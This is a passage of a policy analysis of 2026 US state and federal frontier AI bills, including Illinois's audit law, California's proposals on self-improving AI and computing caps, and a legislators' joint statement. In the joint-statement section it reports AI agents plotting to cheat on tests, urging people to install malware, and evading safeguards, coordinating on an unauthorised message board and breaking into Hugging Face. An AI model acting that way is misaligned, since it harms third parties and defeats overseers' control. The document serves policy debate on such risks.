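|---|---|---|
| SB 3261 | Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | Required safety and child protection plans from frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million |
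| SB 3312 | Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | Required frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency managers |
| SB 3444 | Bill Cunningham, Democrat | Required published safety standards and limited developers' liability for critical harm |
| SB 3368 | Sue Rezin, Republican | Made companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm |
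| SB 2502 | Rachel Ventura, Democrat | Defined AI as a product and set up a way to evaluate its risks |

OpenAI initiated SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or make its own agreement with a federal agency. It would also have had to publish those requirements and a transparency report.

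That trade was generous to developers. People injured in an accident usually sue for negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness, and SB 3444 would have barred negligence suits over the worst harms. Companies that offer their models in Europe also already have to meet many of the European requirements. California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have added a new form of liability without restricting ordinary lawsuits.

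Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet told the subcommittee that a patchwork of state laws was hard on smaller companies. He warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that some companies might stop operating there. The warning doesn't fit Edly-Allen's frontier provisions very well, because they applied only to very large developers and SB 3261's deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days normally and 24 hours in an emergency, matched California's. Catlin had a better case against SB 3261's chatbot rules, which could apply to a company with $25 million in revenue, far smaller than a frontier developer.

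Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association objected to Ventura's bill. She said that AI changes too much to regulate as a product, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the public's First Amendment right to receive information.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who had testified for Utah's HB 286, argued for regulation. He said at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide, and at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Those disclosures were better evidence than California's committee had heard from Kevin Esvelt a year earlier, because they came from companies with an obvious reason to play down the danger. But a developer may issue such a warning because its tests couldn't rule the danger out, not because they showed that a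 novice could succeed.

### Anthropic testifies

Legislators held another hearing in early May on the bill that combined child protection with frontier safety. Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* quotes James Hartmann of Anthropic, who told them that leading AI developers had a duty to work safely. His appearance was a change, since none of the three committees that heard experts between May 2025 and January 2026 seems to have heard from a frontier developer speaking for itself. But his statement would fit almost any safety bill, so it doesn't show which duties Anthropic would accept.

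Daniel Didech, a Democratic member of the Illinois House, argued for third-party regulation and cited people who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. As in Utah, the deaths were a strong reason to regulate chatbots but a weaker one to audit a developer's precautions against biological weapons.

Wisor wanted the attorney general to be able to adapt the law as technology changed. He said AI capabilities doubled "every 100 to 210 days". That is close to METR's range of estimates for how quickly time horizons double, but a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous.

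Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network accepted that chatbots need "meaningful protections" for minors, but argued that different rules in each state would put start-ups out of business without slowing the largest companies. This is a weak objection to frontier AI rules that exempt start-ups, though it may be true of chatbot laws.

### What Illinois added

The resulting law was SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It probably grew out of Edly-Allen's SB 3312, which has almost the same title in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* list of bills. Didech led SB 315 in the House.

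The legislature had passed SB 315 "with broad support" by early June, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). It is unclear from that phrase how many Republicans voted for the bill, since Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers and could have passed it alone.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. He said "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the federal government's failure to do so. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push by the states to build a national framework themselves.

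The main addition to the California and New York model is a yearly audit of a developer's safety practices by an independent third party. ARI argued in November 2025 that without outside verification, California could enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. A regulator that sees only what a company publishes is unlikely to notice if the company skips a test.

Audits help less with companies that promise very little. If auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can find broken promises, but they won't identify promises that were too weak.

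The audits may still matter outside Illinois. A large developer can use much the same framework in all three states, so an auditor working under the Illinois law will often be checking practices the company has described to California and New York. Being third probably helped Illinois too, because companies had already written their frameworks and the audit was the main new cost.

California was moving in the same direction, but more slowly. In June, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, agreed to make two of their bills work together, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office. McNerney's SB 813 proposed a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary safety standards. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 dealt with independent assessors. By mid-September, Governor Gavin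 Newsom had signed bills on independent audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

An expert interviewed by CIO Dive called the California bills a small step towards a uniform standard and said safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations. Witnesses in New York had made the same point in January about audits for discrimination. Unlike Illinois, which required audits first, California began with the standards.

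Connecticut's legislature also passed an AI bill in 2026, SB 5, after broader bills such as SB 2 of 2025 had failed.

### Five legislators ask for a slower pace

On 3 September, the lead sponsors of the three frontier laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The five signatories, all Democrats, were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Didech and Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California.

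The lawmakers cited recent reports that AI agents had plotted to cheat on tests, broken into real companies and tried to get people to install malware. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that in the main incident OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The release also noted that OpenAI was unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model with hacking ability that the company classes as "critical".

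Legislators had lacked this kind of evidence before. Yoshua Bengio's examples in May 2025 all came from experiments, whereas in the Hugging Face case agents compromised the security of a real company that had no part in the test. The harm was still far below the thresholds in the frontier laws, which are set at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

The incident also exposed a gap in SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI might have had no duty under the law to report agents that broke into another company.

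Bores and colleagues called on developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify that they complied. It would last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

The joint statement questioned the speed of AI development itself, a large change from what the same people had asked for in their bills. Wiener had called even SB 1047 a "light touch", and Bores had stressed how little the RAISE Act would cost companies.

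But the legislators were asking companies for a voluntary agreement, not proposing a law. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the agreement shouldn't replace state, federal or international action. They left the companies to settle most of the hard questions, such as how to measure the pace of development and what to do about a developer that refused to join or left. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, which the statement doesn't mention. If competition pushes companies to cut corners, as supporters of the earlier bills argued, the same companies may not reach a voluntary agreement without government pressure.

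### California questions the companies

Bauer-Kahan's committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. This time, members questioned AI company executives as well as experts, and asked about cases where companies had lost control of their agents. "It isn't acceptable just to allow these models to be put into the wild," Bauer-Kahan said (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). She promised a package of bills as soon as the new session began.

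Members also asked the companies to help write the new rules. This was reasonable because a law on how developers use models internally depends on facts that only developers have. Asking for their help also gives the companies an early chance to shape the definitions.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. The letter is better evidence than Anthropic's support for SB 53 that the company would accept stricter rules, because courts could then block its own models. However, a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors might expect courts to block mostly their models.

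Newsom had moved as well. In September, he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety, two years after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The bills of 7 December

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session, according to *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), an unsigned report on the local site Focal News. The most important bills concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that can then do the same. Becker, the Democratic state senator behind one of them, feared growth in capabilities that would "blow through our ability to control it". A few days earlier, the National Security Agency had warned that AI might break some forms of encryption.

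Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two leading bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A second Focal News report, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), attributes the moratorium to McNerney.

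| Bill | Lead legislator | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Make developers assess and address severe threats before they use a model internally or release it; assign state-chosen evaluators to large developers; strengthen whistleblower protection; let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release |
| SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Josh Becker | Require monthly, independently verified reports on how developers divide their computing power; let the same office limit the computing power that goes to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research |
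| Pause on self-improving AI | Jerry McNerney | Temporarily stop the development of recursive self-improvement |
| Oversight bill | Jerry McNerney | Require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators |

Another proposal would create criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned founders about prison because of that bill's perjury clause, and the warning would be much closer to justified for this proposal.

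AB 1 is stricter than SB 1047 in at least one important way. It would let an agency stop training by emergency order, whereas SB 1047 relied mainly on lawsuits by the attorney general. The attention to internal use also follows from the Hugging Face case, which happened during testing, too early for a law that takes effect only when a company releases a model.

### How SB 27's limits would work

Under SB 27, a developer would report how much of its computing power went to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share for frontier research and require a minimum share for safety. In *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Focal News describes a cap on self-improvement work that the office would review every three months. Its later report instead describes a power that the office could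 use only after certain findings. The first version would restrict companies from the start, but the second might never restrict them.

Limiting the share of computing power that a developer can devote to frontier research doesn't limit the total amount. If the cap were 30%, a developer that doubled its computing power could double the amount it used for frontier research and still comply. To limit the total, the state would have to lower the percentage as companies grew, which may be why the bill provides for regular reviews.

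Developers would also have reason to dispute what belongs in each category. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves both safety and the product. Independent evaluators could more easily check how many chips a project used than decide what it was for.

McNerney's pause has a similar problem with definitions. Large developers increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Representative George Whitesides's office. Pausing all such use would halt much of the industry's research, while pausing only AI working without people might stop very little until the technology had advanced further. By then, it could be hard to tell when a developer had violated the pause.

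This would demand a lot from the Office of Emergency Services, which would have to decide when a model was too dangerous to train. In 2024, Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, doubted that California could hire enough experts for a much smaller regulator. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation had not been determined yet. He also said SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving developers but didn't name them.

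Supporters worry that legislation could take effect too late. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote with "great uncertainty" that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. An ordinary California bill passed that year wouldn't take effect until January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Supporters and likely opponents

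Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project back both AB 1 and SB 27. The two advocacy groups had also backed SB 53, but Bonta is a much more powerful ally. In November, he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face. At a press conference on 7 December, he said existing laws already apply to AI companies, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. That position is slightly at odds with the case for new laws, though AB 1 is meant to prevent damage that a lawsuit would address only afterwards.

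Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on safety standards, said at the same event that companies largely don't follow basic safety practices because none of them will risk falling behind. If he is right, a legal limit on all the leading developers could help those that would like to slow down. It would not bind a competitor in China, and this is likely to be one of the main arguments against it.

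Some companies have asked for regulation in general terms. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. A Microsoft paper recommends graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Neither endorses SB 27, and graduated safeguards could be much looser than a cap on computing power. Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, have both supported new measures, but Becerra will decide whether to sign these bills.

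Opponents haven't yet had a hearing to make their case, because the session doesn't start in earnest until 4 January. The trade groups that called SB 53's $1 million fine excessive will presumably object to an agency that can shut down a training run.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Congress could override much of the package. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had introduced it by early December, and a new Congress begins on 3 January.

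The preemption clause seems to fit the new California bills closely because tests before internal use, limits on research computing and a pause on AI self-improvement all regulate development. Other bills in the package might not be preempted, such as Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 11, which would stop companies from selling sensitive personal information. Ward's AB 25 is harder to classify because it would limit the use of workers' data to train AI that could replace them, and training is part of development.

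If Congress passed the draft early in 2027, the preemption would last until early 2030. That would cover the period that most worries Woodside, so the strength of the federal framework would matter more than the length of the pause on state laws. Democrats will hold majorities in the Congress that takes office in January, and they may want stronger federal rules in exchange for any preemption.

The new bills also strengthen Kevin Frazier's argument that a state that regulates training makes rules for people who can't vote there. His argument is much stronger against a California agency that could stop a training run or slow a company's research than it was against SB 53. Supporters can answer that the danger also crosses state lines and that Congress has had years to act. Those are reasons to act, but they don't show that California is the right government to do it.

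### Have Republicans joined?

There is little sign that Republicans in the states support limits on AI development. No Republican signed the September statement, and the lead legislators of the main California bills are all Democrats. Some Republicans support individual parts of the agenda. Rezin wanted strict liability rules for chatbots in Illinois, and Sarah Lightner's Michigan bill would require outside audits of frontier developers. At least one Republican must also have voted for an earlier version of McNerney's SB 813, which concerned voluntary standards rather than a cap on research. The California Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and Democrats held only 30 seats.

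A few Republicans in Congress have gone further. Pat Harrigan of North Carolina joined Whitesides, a California Democrat, on the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would require the largest developers to be able to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.

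A federal bill is easier for a Republican to sponsor than a state bill because the White House objects to states regulating AI development. A member of Congress can call for a shutdown power without taking the states' side in that dispute, but a state legislator like Doug Fiefia cannot. Neither federal bill would limit how fast AI is developed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network promoted the kill switch as a way to help American AI accelerate, comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast. A Republican could accept that argument and still vote against SB 27.
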